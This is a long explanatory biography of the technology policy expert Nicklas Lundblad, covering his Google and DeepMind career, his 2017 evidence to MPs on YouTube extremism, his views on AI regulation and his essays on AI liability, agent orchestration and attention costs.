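# Nicklas Lundblad, former head of public policy at Google DeepMind

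## Career and present position

Nicklas Berild Lundblad is a Swedish technology policy expert and writer who used to lead public policy at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. He no longer works there. Politecnico di Torino's *Anticipatory Learning and AI* (2026), the notice for his online seminar on 27 April 2026, describes him as "an independent writer, researcher and public policy expert". Before DeepMind, he held senior policy posts at Google and at the payments company Stripe. His books include *The Future Habit*, on foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to make better decisions now.

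### What a public policy function does

A company's public policy staff follow proposed laws and represent the company to governments. When a legislature publishes a draft AI law, they read it, ask engineers and lawyers what compliance would involve, agree a position with senior management and argue for it in meetings, written consultations and parliamentary hearings. They also tell colleagues what worries officials and which rules are likely to pass. Part of the job is public writing. Google DeepMind advertised for a head of government partnerships who knew "the machinery of government" and could turn the company's internal expertise into published material on AI governance.

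Policy work at DeepMind also involves research. OECD's profile *Jennifer Bernal* describes a former Google policy manager who became DeepMind's acting head of policy and whose duties include making sure that its research reflects the public interest in safe and ethical AI. Sebastien Krier helps shape the company's policies on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. MATS's *Sebastien Krier (Seb)* places his post between research and strategy.

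This work is distinct from safety research. Safety researchers run experiments on models, for instance to find out whether a model deceives its users or how training changes its behaviour. A policy officer uses their findings, perhaps to tell a ministry which tests a law could sensibly require. Policy work overlaps more with legal work. Company lawyers mostly advise on what the law already requires, while policy staff concentrate on how it may change. However, King's College London's *Amy Merrick* describes a senior DeepMind lawyer who guides conversations with governments and shapes new AI regulation. The company keeps the teams formally separate, but in Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, one vice president oversees legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance.

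### From Stockholm to DeepMind

The fullest account of Lundblad's career, the OECD's 2023 speaker profile *Nicklas Lundblad*, lists a master's degree in law and a bachelor's in theoretical philosophy from Stockholm University, and a doctorate in informatics from Gothenburg. He published his first article on technology politics, about cryptography, in 1994, according to *Google and Public Policy* (2010), Bay Area Science's announcement of a talk he gave at Stanford. He later co-founded the Swedish current affairs magazine *Neo* and became senior executive vice president of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce.

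At Google he first built the policy team for the Nordic countries. The company then recruited him to set up a team for long-term policy research and strategy at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. According to re:publica's *Nicklas Lundblad*, a 2017 conference profile, he spent three and a half years there before returning to Sweden in 2013 to head European public policy. As vice president he was responsible for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2010, while working for Google, he also sat on a council advising Sweden's technology minister and on foreign minister Carl Bildt's reference group on internet freedom. From November 2014 he was also an adjunct professor at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, according to its announcement, *Nicklas Lundblad from Google, new adjunct professor at INDEK* (2014).

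His biographies disagree about when he joined Google. Impact CEE's *Nicklas Lundblad*, a conference profile from 2023, places him at the Chamber of Commerce in 2009, which conflicts with an unbroken career at Google from 2007. The 2007 date is better supported. Lundblad himself gave it to a committee of British MPs, and Stanford University and re:publica also use it. The 2010 talk announcement already placed the Chamber before Google. He could have left Google for the Chamber and returned, but none of these profiles mentions a break. If the OECD's figure of 13 years at Google is counted from 2007, he left in about 2020.

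Lundblad then joined Stripe. The OECD and Impact CEE both list him as its global head of technology policy, while the author page of his publisher, Biteback Publishing, gives his title as "VP of Public Policy".

His title at DeepMind also varies between sources. The OECD's speaker profile and directory entry, both titled *Nicklas Lundblad*, list him as head of global policy and public affairs, and the directory entry also records his seats on two expert groups. Impact CEE billed him in 2023 as director of public policy, and Biteback shortens the post to head of global policy. These look like different labels for one job, though a formal change of title could also explain them. The OECD directory and Impact CEE both describe the job as "building a mandate for solving intelligence to accelerate science and benefit humanity". This makes the head of policy responsible for winning consent to the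 company's whole research programme, which is a broader job than commenting on bills.

### When he left, and who runs policy now

Lundblad was at DeepMind by 2023. A podcast host introduced him as its policy director in December 2024, and he was independent by late April 2026, so he probably left between those dates. None of his biographies gives a start date, a departure date or a reason for leaving. He is a senior fellow at CEPA, a think tank, whose undated profile of him is outdated and still lists him at DeepMind.

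Owen Larter now heads public policy at Google DeepMind. *Scaling Laws*, a June podcast from the law and security publication Lawfare, gives his title as senior director and head of frontier policy and public affairs (Frazier and Larter, 2026). His Lawfare author page, *Owen Larter*, omits the word "frontier". The podcast's subjects suggest that the post now covers international coordination after a summit between the United States and China, DeepMind's partnerships with national governments, the industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the slow spread of AI into ordinary use.

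Neither Lawfare page mentions Lundblad, so someone else may have run the team between him and Larter. Bernal's time as acting head is undated and could have come before Lundblad arrived or after he left.

### The YouTube hearings

One episode from Lundblad's years at Google is recorded almost word for word because it took place before a committee of the British Parliament. It concerned extremist videos on YouTube, which Google owns. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee had announced an inquiry in July 2016, a month after the murder of the MP Jo Cox. According to Wilkins (2017), in *Parliamentary Home Affairs Committee report on abuse, hate, and extremism online*, the committee's May 2017 report found the social media companies "shamefully far" from tackling illegal and dangerous content. The MPs asked the government to consult on stronger laws and a system of fines.

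Lundblad represented Google on 19 December 2017, when the committee questioned Google, Twitter and Facebook again. The transcript, the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017), shows that he based his defence on the scale of Google's moderation. He said Google had 4,500 people acting on harmful content that summer and would have 10,000 by the end of 2018. Staff first identified a new kind of harmful video and collected examples, as many as two million for violent extremism. They used these to train software that searched for similar material, and a person made the final decision. Lundblad estimated that the software did the work of roughly 180,000 people working 40-hour weeks. He also promised a first public report in the spring on complaints, removals and response times.

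Yvette Cooper, the Labour MP in the chair, welcomed the news that YouTube now searched for such content without waiting for complaints. She then turned to a propaganda video for National Action, a neo-Nazi group that the government had banned. YouTube had agreed to remove it, but she had found it on another channel within a month, and again after that. She had raised the matter with YouTube's chief executive and with Kent Walker, a senior vice president of Google, and the process had lasted about eight months. She asked why YouTube, which had long used matching software to catch pirated pop songs, had taken so long to use it against a banned group.

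Lundblad called the delay disappointing, explained that uploaders altered the videos to escape detection, and said that Google had removed 135 of them, some within hours and with no more than five views. He credited the committee's "harsh and rightful criticism" with a "sea change" that year. He told Cooper, "I think we will be closing that gap with the help of the machines."

Cooper also complained that YouTube had begun to recommend other far-right material to her, including the channel Red Ice TV, because she had searched for the National Action video. Lundblad replied that recommendations followed what a person had already watched, and he accepted that a "funnel of vulnerability" existed. As a remedy, Google left some offensive videos online but put them behind a warning screen, disabled comments and excluded them from recommendations. Cooper objected that Red Ice was not restricted in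 this way. Lundblad said he would ask the reviewers to look at it.

That reply, which he gave in similar form about an abusive comment, shows a weakness in the policy role. Lundblad was answering for other teams' decisions, and he could pass a complaint to them but could not rule on it on the spot. He was better placed to answer questions of principle. When the Conservative MP Tim Loughton proposed making users prove their identity before posting, Lundblad answered that some people needed anonymity, including domestic abuse survivors who shared their experiences on YouTube. Asked whether the communications regulator Ofcom should have more control, he declined to answer yes or no. He said that ten pieces of British legislation already covered parts of Google's services, and he was open to broadcasting rules for the small set of channels whose content YouTube produced itself.

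Less than three months later the National Action video was back. On 8 March 2018 Yvette Cooper complained to the Speaker that the committee had raised it with Google seven times in a year (Parallel Parliament, *Yvette Cooper*, 2018). The committee held an emergency session on 13 March. Google sent William McCants, who had worked on counterterrorism policy at YouTube for four months, and he apologised for four National Action videos that the company had left online.

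He explained in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that software had flagged three of the four videos and a person had flagged the fourth, but human reviewers had wrongly let them stay up. The software usually removed a video by itself only when it exactly matched a known one, so altered copies went to reviewers, who mostly saw Islamist propaganda. YouTube had taken down only about 150 National Action videos in a year, too few for general reviewers to learn the group's symbols. Lundblad had expected machines to close the gap, but in these cases the mistakes were made by the people who reviewed the flagged videos. Cooper was not persuaded that the software deserved the credit, since the video looked to her "absolutely identical" to the ones she had already reported.

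McCants also defended his colleague's evidence, saying that Lundblad had promised to do better and "did not promise perfection". That is a fair reading of the December transcript, but Google had made stronger claims in writing. Cooper read out a letter from October 2017 in which YouTube said that it blocked exact duplicates of banned videos before they went live and regularly swept for National Action content. In December Lundblad had said that half of terrorist material came down within two hours and 70 per cent within eight. In March McCants described YouTube as "getting faster and faster" but gave the same two figures, which showed no improvement.

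The committee pressed him on who had made the four decisions, and he could not say where those reviewers worked or whether YouTube employed them. Cooper asked for the numbers of contractors and employees and for details of their training. Two days later Lundblad wrote to the committee about YouTube's moderation and review processes. UK Parliament's *Hate crime and its violent consequences inquiry* lists the letter among the inquiry's papers.

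Google later told the government that it had published quarterly figures on YouTube's enforcement since spring 2018, as it had promised. The MPs remained unsatisfied. At a hearing after the March 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, the Labour MP Stephen Doughty told YouTube, Facebook and Twitter that their systems were "simply not working" and called the result "a cesspit", Press Gazette reported. No single ruling or settlement closed the dispute, and the inquiry's page lists letters to the companies up to July 2019 but no final report.

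YouTube slowly moved towards Cooper's position on far-right channels. In June 2019 it banned supremacist videos outright, as Abril reported for Fortune in *YouTube Finally Bans Supremacist Videos After 14 Years. What Took So Long?* (2019). On 17 October that year, 22 months after Lundblad told Cooper that he would ask the reviewers to look at Red Ice TV, YouTube removed the channel for "multiple or severe violations" of its hate speech policy, according to Media Matters' *White nationalist Red Ice TV is promoting a backup channel* (2019). The channel had 335,000 subscribers by then, according to SPLC's *YouTube Takes Down Red Ice’s Main Channel* (2019). Its founder immediately opened a backup channel, which YouTube removed within days.

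## Speaking for Google DeepMind on AI regulation

Lundblad set out his case on AI regulation most fully in Google DeepMind's *The Balancing Act* (2024), a 53-minute conversation with Professor Hannah Fry, who presents the company's podcast, released in early December. The company had commissioned the programme and billed him as its director of public policy, so he was speaking as its representative. Several of Fry's 22 questions were nevertheless sceptical. The most detailed account of his answers is dasarpai's *The Balancing Act*, a set of notes by the blogger Hari Thapliyal. Thapliyal paraphrases, so the notes are better evidence of Lundblad's positions than of his wording.

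### A broad idea of regulation

Lundblad distinguished regulation from legislation. He borrowed from Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* the idea that four forces regulate how people use a technology: laws, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how engineers build it. For example, if software produces fake photographs, parliament can outlaw deceptive uses, newspapers can refuse unlabelled pictures, customers can choose a more careful supplier, and the developer can build in a hidden watermark, as Google DeepMind does with its SynthID tool.

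This definition is useful because a law alone rarely determines how people use a product. It also suits a technology company, since the company's own design decisions then count as a form of regulation. But a company can reverse those decisions whenever it likes, while only a legislature can repeal a law.

Lundblad did not argue that governments should stay out of AI. According to the dasarpai notes, he contrasted the present mood with the libertarianism of John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which told governments to leave the early internet alone. He also thought a clear rule could encourage invention by giving companies a goal, as emissions standards did for electric cars.

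### Precaution against costs and benefits

Fry asked Lundblad to compare how different parts of the world regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act is a single law covering many industries. It is risk-based, meaning its rules become stricter as the possible harm rises. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Most other uses face light rules or none. The United States has mostly left AI to the bodies that already oversee each sector, such as health care or education.

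Lundblad traced this to two principles. Europe favours precaution, under which a developer must reduce possible harms before releasing a product. American regulators more often weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a hospital program would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause five. A regulator weighing costs and benefits would probably approve it, while a precautionary regulator would first ask the developer to show that it had done everything possible to prevent the five.

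The contrast between American and European regulation is less sharp in practice. American regulators demand proof of safety before a new drug goes on sale, and the EU leaves most AI uses nearly free of special rules. Lundblad treated the different systems as experiments from which everyone would learn, but his sympathies were closer to the American side. He wanted regulators to count the benefits of AI as well as its risks, especially in medicine and climate change, and he suggested judging regulation partly by how quickly AI spread through the economy. That last measure is open to criticism, because harmful products can spread quickly too.

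### Why he wanted rules on harms

His central proposal was that rules should target harms rather than the technology itself. In its YouTube description of *The Balancing Act*, Google DeepMind said he favoured "harm reduction rather than outright bans". Fry objected that governments do regulate some technologies directly, such as plutonium and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. She then asked whether his approach required knowing the harms in advance.

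Lundblad accepted that nobody could predict every way a system might fail. No finite number of tests can show that a system will never fail, and people use general-purpose models in ways the developer never tried. Developers also have to decide how strict to make a filter, since a stricter one blocks more harmless requests as well as more dangerous ones.

Bias, one of the harms he discussed with Fry, shows why a developer cannot simply certify a system as safe. In an invented example, a bank's software refuses loans to people it expects to default. In each of two groups of applicants, the software catches 80 per cent of those who would default and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of those who would repay.

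| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 100 |
| Rightly refused | 240 | 80 |
| Wrongly refused | 70 | 90 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 23% | 53% |

The software makes errors at the same rates in both groups, so by one definition it is fair. Yet more than half of the refusals in group B are mistakes, against fewer than a quarter in group A. The bank could relax the rule for group B until its refusals were correct as often as group A's. But it would then wrongly refuse fewer than 3 per cent of reliable applicants in group B while still wrongly refusing 10 per cent in group A, giving group A a grievance. Unless the software predicts perfectly or the two groups default equally often, no adjustment removes both complaints.

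Someone therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness matters more, and the answer may differ between a bank and a cancer clinic. This is the reasoning behind a socio-technical approach, which means judging an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Lundblad supported this approach with the philosopher Hans Jonas's point that every use of technology is an exercise of power. In the example, the bank holds that power, and someone who examined only the software would miss how the bank treats the people it refuses.

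The argument works well for loans, but it is weaker for harms that depend mainly on what a model can do. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger is much the same whichever business deploys it, and the business probably can't test for that danger as well as the developer can. Fry's plutonium comparison fits this case better than Lundblad's principle.

### What he wanted from companies and governments

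Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested regulating frontier models in a couple of years. In the episode, Fry asked Lundblad, "Why not now?" He replied that strict rules on the newest models might stifle innovation. He preferred to build testing institutions and benchmarks first, and to develop the rules as evidence came in. But AI companies hold much of that evidence, so a government that waits for it depends on their willingness to share, unless it has legal powers to demand it.

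Lundblad saw talks between companies and officials as an exchange in which companies would explain the technology and officials would bring democratic values and public priorities. He thought the public sector needed expertise for officials to take part as equals, and he also called for more public money for AI research to balance the private sector's dominance.

Fry asked whether anyone could trust companies pursuing a profit. According to the dasarpai notes, Lundblad said self-regulation could work if it came with transparency, external audits and government oversight.

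She also asked which applications the company considered off limits, and the notes refer to its published AI principles. Two months later, in February 2025, Google rewrote those principles and dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. His conditions about audits and oversight matter so much because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise but can't exempt itself from a law.

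### At the OECD and around the summits

Lundblad's best-documented work with governments took place at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets widely used principles for AI. In March 2023 he joined a panel at its conference on AI and work. According to the OECD's *AI Foresight* (2023), he wanted institutions that would help different data systems work together. He also warned of "evolutionary traps", in which people credit a fluent machine with a mind because they tend to assume that anything competent understands what it is doing. He and Hamish Hobbs, an adviser to the OECD's foresight unit, called for new frameworks for AI systems that act more independently.

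He closed with the biologist Edward O. Wilson's remark that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". His remedy was to improve the institutions, and he made much the same case to Fry in 2024. According to the OECD summary, only Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, another panellist, suggested slowing development to avoid a race between companies.

He also belonged to two OECD expert groups. His OECD directory entry is the only evidence that he belonged to the one on AI risk and accountability. The other, on AI futures, studied how AI might develop and what governments could do early. The OECD (2023) summary of its first meeting, on 13 July 2023, lists him as a participant, along with people from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Some participants complained of a tendency "to regulate too early and fast on hypothetical harms". Lundblad made a similar argument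 17 months later, but he may not have been among those who made the complaint at the meeting. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the group met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to identify the speaker.

Lundblad is not on the participant list for the second meeting, which the OECD held in two sessions that September (OECD, 2024). By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the summary of its fifth meeting (OECD, 2024). Its work fed into the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, whose ten priorities include clearer liability rules and "red lines" that AI must not cross. Of the two, red lines are closer to the bans that Lundblad was wary of. The group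 kept its discussions anonymous, so his influence on the priorities cannot be measured.

His part in the international AI summits is less clear still. Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's summary, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Google DeepMind)*, the company's written response for the first summit described its internal safety council and its tests of models. Before the second, Tom Lue, the vice president whose responsibilities include public policy, signed the company's article *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which credited Bletchley with new AI safety institutes and an international scientific report. Jennifer Beroshi, another policy manager, spoke about regulation in June 2024 in Analysys Mason's *Google DeepMind’s vision*. Lundblad may have drafted papers or attended meetings, since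 this was his department's work, but his biographies mention none of the summits.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

In Seoul, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable risks. They also promised to be open about how they applied the framework, though they could withhold commercially sensitive information. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them.

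Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) wrote to Hassabis accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had signed in Seoul. Politicians from several British parties backed the complaint, including the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne, who said, "Big Tech shouldn't be above the commitments they make."

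Google's first explanation, given to TechCrunch in April, was that the March release was experimental. In August a spokesperson told Time that the company was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

The experimental label is a poor defence, because the public could already use the model and was exposed to any dangers it posed. Google's claim to have kept its word is harder to dismiss, because the Seoul text requires openness but sets no date for a report on each model. The company could therefore publish late and still say it had complied. This supports the main objection to Lundblad's case, that a company gains from flexible rules and voluntary promises because it ends up interpreting them itself. Nothing connects Lundblad with the decision to publish late, and he may already have left, but the release fell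 short of the transparency he had told Fry self-regulation needed.

The objection has limits. Strict rules can also help a company of Google's size, which can afford lawyers and testers that a small competitor cannot, so flexible rules were not obviously the most profitable thing for Lundblad to ask for. Google DeepMind has also since widened its outside testing. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the firms that test its models when it announced a partnership with the AI Security Institute. But these firms are the company's partners, and an auditor with a legal right to enter the company and publish findings would be a stronger check.

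### Brussels and Washington since the podcast

The AI Act has since tested Lundblad's argument in practice. In July 2025 the European Commission ruled out any delay. Duties for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025 and those for high-risk systems a year later, according to the international law firm Skadden (2025). In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal was part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and by May 2026 the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states were negotiating over it, according to Skadden (2026). That August, Wiklund (2026) recalled in *Så påverkas du*, an explainer for the magazine Ny Teknik, that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called the Act "confusing".

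Lundblad had warned against writing detailed rules before anyone knew how to test for compliance, and the lack of standards supports that warning. The timetable fits less well with his argument that regulation should concentrate on uses. The high-risk rules, which mostly cover uses such as hiring and credit, were the ones the Commission sought to postpone. The duties on general-purpose models, which apply however the models are used, were due to start a year earlier. Regulating uses requires a workable standard for each one, and there are far more uses than companies making the most powerful models.

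The United States has moved towards the mixture of self-regulation and audit that he described. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Google and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

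That deadline falls almost exactly two years after Fry asked why regulation should wait a couple of years. The accord adds the external audits that Lundblad considered necessary, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after they choose their auditors.

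## Essays on liability, AI agents and national security

Lundblad publishes his own views in *Unpredictable Patterns*, a free newsletter he started in about 2020 to offer "new lenses" on many subjects. It usually appears weekly and had reached 178 issues by mid-2026, according to the directory Reletter.

Between May and July 2025, Lundblad wrote essays on AI liability, national security and the regulation of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision). Two essays from spring 2026 discuss how people and machines should share the work of thinking, and what happens to public institutions when anyone can send an agent to deal with them. These essays do not state Google DeepMind's position.

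### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Liability law fits the principle Lundblad defended at DeepMind, that rules should target harms rather than technology. It applies only after someone suffers a loss, so legislators don't have to predict every way a system could fail. The subtitle of issue 120, from 24 May 2025, mentions "the many possible liability regimes", the legal rules that decide who pays when something causes harm, and "A CDA 230 for AI". Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from liability for what their users post.

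To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its product or activity causes even if the company was careful. An immunity such as Section 230 blocks a claim regardless of what the injured person can prove.

In an invented example, a woman asks a travel company's AI agent to book flights to a family wedding on 7 June. The invitation gives the date in the American style, as 6/7, and the agent spends $5,000 of her money on non-refundable tickets for 6 July. The airline did nothing wrong and keeps the money, so she tries to recover it from the travel company.

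| Regime | What she has to prove | Who bears the $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this caused the wrong booking | The company if she proves it, otherwise she does |
| Strict liability | The agent's error caused her loss | The company, however careful it was |
| Immunity | No proof is enough | She does |

A real case would be more complicated, because courts in many countries restrict claims for purely financial losses, and the travel company's terms might exclude them. If she had clicked past a screen showing the July date, a court might hold her 20 per cent responsible and reduce her award to $4,000.

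The travel company might also recover the money from the model's developer. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, says that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, who may then have a claim against the company that designed or trained the model. He adds that much depends on whether the deployer fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further for its own purposes. If the travel company had trained the agent on European bookings, the model's developer could reasonably blame that training for the misread date.

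The choice of regime also affects how hard companies try to prevent mistakes. Suppose the agent makes a $5,000 error once in every 10,000 bookings, an average of 50 cents a booking. A screen asking customers to confirm the month in words would prevent the error for 20 cents a booking. Under strict liability, the company saves 30 cents a booking by adding the screen. Under an immunity, the screen still costs 20 cents, and the company gains only its customers' goodwill. Negligence should give the same result as strict liability, because a court would probably find it unreasonable to leave out such a cheap precaution, but the customer first has to show what went wrong.

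### The problem of proof

In *The social design of cognition*, published in Unpredictable Patterns in April 2026, Lundblad writes that most people cannot explain how a fridge works, but somebody can. He expects AI to produce knowledge and technology that people can use but nobody understands. The essay is about knowledge rather than the courts, but a customer who has to explain an AI agent's mistake to a judge faces the same problem.

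Geistfeld (2026) writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many legal scholars think AI's opacity will usually make negligence infeasible to prove, so mainstream theory favours strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially. Geistfeld disagrees and argues that the theory is biased towards that answer.

Unexpected AI errors are also a problem because negligence law generally holds people liable only for harms they could have foreseen. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes tying liability to the reason for the failure, which would require developers to trace the provenance of their workflows. In the wedding case, such a record could show whether the model misread the date or the travel company had told it to use European dates. The proposal helps only if the reason can be found, and some errors may have no short explanation.

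European legislators have tried to make claims easier to prove. Tran (2026) recounts in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the EU revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted a separate AI Liability Directive. Tran describes these reforms and related proposals as moving part of the burden of proof to developers and deployers, for example by presuming that a system was defective until the company shows otherwise. The traveller would then not need to explain the agent's reasoning, because the company would have to show that the agent had worked properly. That would be hard to show when the ticket was for the wrong month.

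American product law is also less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, points to the 1998 Third Restatement of Torts, an influential guide for judges. The Restatement replaced strict liability for faulty designs with a test that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, much as negligence does. A customer who sued over a booking agent's design might therefore still have to argue about reasonable precautions.

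Insurance could compensate people without settling whose fault an error was. An insurer could cover the wrong bookings in the example for just over 50 cents each. Tran notes that major insurers are already piloting policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. The insurance market works best where victims are easy to identify and losses are easy to count. For catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, governments often have to cover losses above a ceiling, and Tran questions whether the public should underwrite private AI risks in the same way.

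### Should AI companies have an immunity?

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three aims behind the immunities for internet companies: promoting economic activity and innovation, protecting free speech, and encouraging companies to deal with illegal content. The first aim also applies to AI agents, since a few large claims could ruin a small developer. The other two are harder to apply to the wedding flights, because a booking is hardly speech and the travel company has far more control over its agent than a website has over millions of users.

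It is also unclear whether the existing Section 230 covers AI. The law protects a service from liability for information that "another" provider supplied, but not for its own content. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that it is disputed which of these a model's output is. An agent's purchase looks even less like information from another provider, so immunity for agents would probably need a new law.

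In *AI and Liability* (2026), published in The Guardian, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders reject the idea, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If companies could blame faulty software, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with machines that nobody had to answer for. In a link post with the same title, the programmer Willison (2026) connects the essay to a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI overviews, the summaries it shows in search results.

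Schneier and Sanders accept that AI lawyers and doctors might then not be profitable. People who can't afford a human lawyer or doctor could lose a real benefit, and Lundblad had told Hannah Fry that regulators should count such benefits. But an immunity leaves the losses from mistakes with customers, who usually can't inspect or improve the system. If society wants the service despite its errors, insurance or a cap on damages would keep it running and leave customers with less of the loss.

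The comparison with human staff is imperfect, however, because software has no legal duty to break. The rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs applies only when an employee has committed one, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* Courts can pretend that a person had acted in the software's place, but the institute warns that this may hide important differences between people and AI systems. It prefers a legal framework that lets courts consider AI systems in their own right.

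American policy has moved slightly towards immunity for developers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, a White House framework in 2026 advised states against making developers pay when other people break the law with their models. That would protect a developer if a thief used its agent to buy tickets with a stolen card, but not in the case of the wedding flights, where nobody used the agent unlawfully.

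California has concentrated on disclosure. Its governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill on liability for harm, and a year later signed S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that S.B. 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million. That is a small sum for the companies the law covers, so civil claims would remain the larger financial threat.

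### Systems built from many parts

So far the travel company's agent has been a single system from one company. In practice, different companies might supply a model that reads the invitation, another that searches for flights, a third that compares prices and a payment tool that then buys the tickets. Beatriz Botero Arcila argues in a report for Mozilla, introduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that having so many participants makes it hard to find the cause of an accident, or the several mistakes that led to it.

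Lundblad titled issue 124, from 22 June 2025, "Regulating orchestration". Orchestration means arranging several models, tools and people to do one job. The subtitle refers to "abandoning the ontology of 'models'", that is, no longer treating the single model as the basic unit of regulation.

Rules for single models can miss two kinds of failure. The first is the accumulation of small errors along a chain of steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole chain is right about 82 per cent of the time. The second comes from how the parts fit together. The model that searches for flights may treat the date as already checked, while the model that read the invitation leaves checking to the payment stage. Testing each model on its own might not reveal the problem.

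Both kinds of failure are reasons to regulate how agents are arranged as well as the models themselves. But a company can rearrange its agents quickly, and a regulator could never approve every combination in advance. A more practical rule would require the deployer to assign checking to one part of the system and to keep records of what each part did. Tests of single models would still be necessary because one capable model can pose some dangers by itself, such as helping with biological weapons.

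In *The social design of cognition*, Lundblad uses the broader term "configuration" for these arrangements, which also include people. He argues that no configuration is neutral, because an organisation can easily arrange for its people to think as little as possible. He proposes a rule named after the French philosopher Simone Weil: "Cognition should be configured so as to maximize human agency." He intends the rule to guide companies that adopt AI and governments that regulate it.

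The rule requires more than a human in the loop, a person who reviews or approves a machine's decision at some point. Lundblad wants the people in a system to be "attending, not just present". An employee of the travel company who had to approve 400 bookings in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each and would soon approve them by habit. If the agent handled ordinary trips alone and passed on only the 20 with conflicting dates, she would have 24 minutes for each. The rule is part of his wider interest in judgment-preserving design, which means building AI systems so that people keep exercising and training their own judgment.

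The rule's weak point is the word "maximize". In a footnote, Lundblad asks whether it means agency now or in the long run, and whether it means the individual's agency or the group's. He left these questions open on purpose because he wanted the principle to start a political discussion. As it stands, the principle is therefore a poor legal standard. An inspector can confirm that an employee approved a booking but not that she thought about it. The inspector could test this by adding deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many she catches, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

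### The token race

*The token race*, an essay in Unpredictable Patterns, starts from a May 2026 Financial Times report that English councils would try an AI tool to speed up planning decisions. They were doing so partly because residents were using AI to write objections, which can add to councils' work. Lundblad writes that governments are supposed to adopt AI agents after careful planning, but may end up doing so in self-defence. He calls the report a "weak signal" and offers the idea as a hypothesis. Google, his former employer, provided the councils' tool. He cites a headline that names the company but doesn't mention it in his discussion.

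Lundblad starts from the economist Herbert Simon's observation that an abundance of information creates a shortage of attention. Search engines and social networks became businesses by allocating that attention. He thinks AI can produce more of it. Many institutions work only because attention is scarce. A queue for concert tickets rewards people willing to wait, and it stops working when everyone can send an agent to wait for them. Academic journals depend on papers being harder to write than to review, so large numbers of machine-written papers overwhelm the reviewers.

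Attention of this kind still costs money, because AI models process text in small chunks called tokens and customers usually pay by the token. If residents send more objections, the council must buy more tokens to read them. Residents may then respond with even more objections, and the decisions may be no better in the end.

The argument is weaker for planning than it first appears, because English councils have to consider the relevant points in objections rather than count letters. If 4,000 letters raise the same eight points about traffic and daylight, software can group them and an official can assess each point once. Councils would face a real increase in work if AI helped residents raise hundreds of different points, each with evidence that someone has to check, and some of those points would deserve an answer.

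In Lundblad's stronger example, a tax authority could use AI to examine every transaction of a multinational company, and would gain as long as the extra revenue exceeded the cost of the tokens. The company would deploy its own agents to contest each finding. Lundblad expects deadlock, then an informal ceasefire in which neither side attacks because both would waste too much. He calls this "mutually assured depletion", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

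Small companies would suffer from that ceasefire. If a tax authority expected to spend $600,000 pursuing a large company and recover only $500,000 after the company's defence, it would do better to spend $5,000 examining a small firm that owed $40,000 and couldn't afford its own agents. If authorities made such choices across the economy, the largest companies would face the least scrutiny, and Lundblad fears that the tax system would gradually lose its legitimacy.

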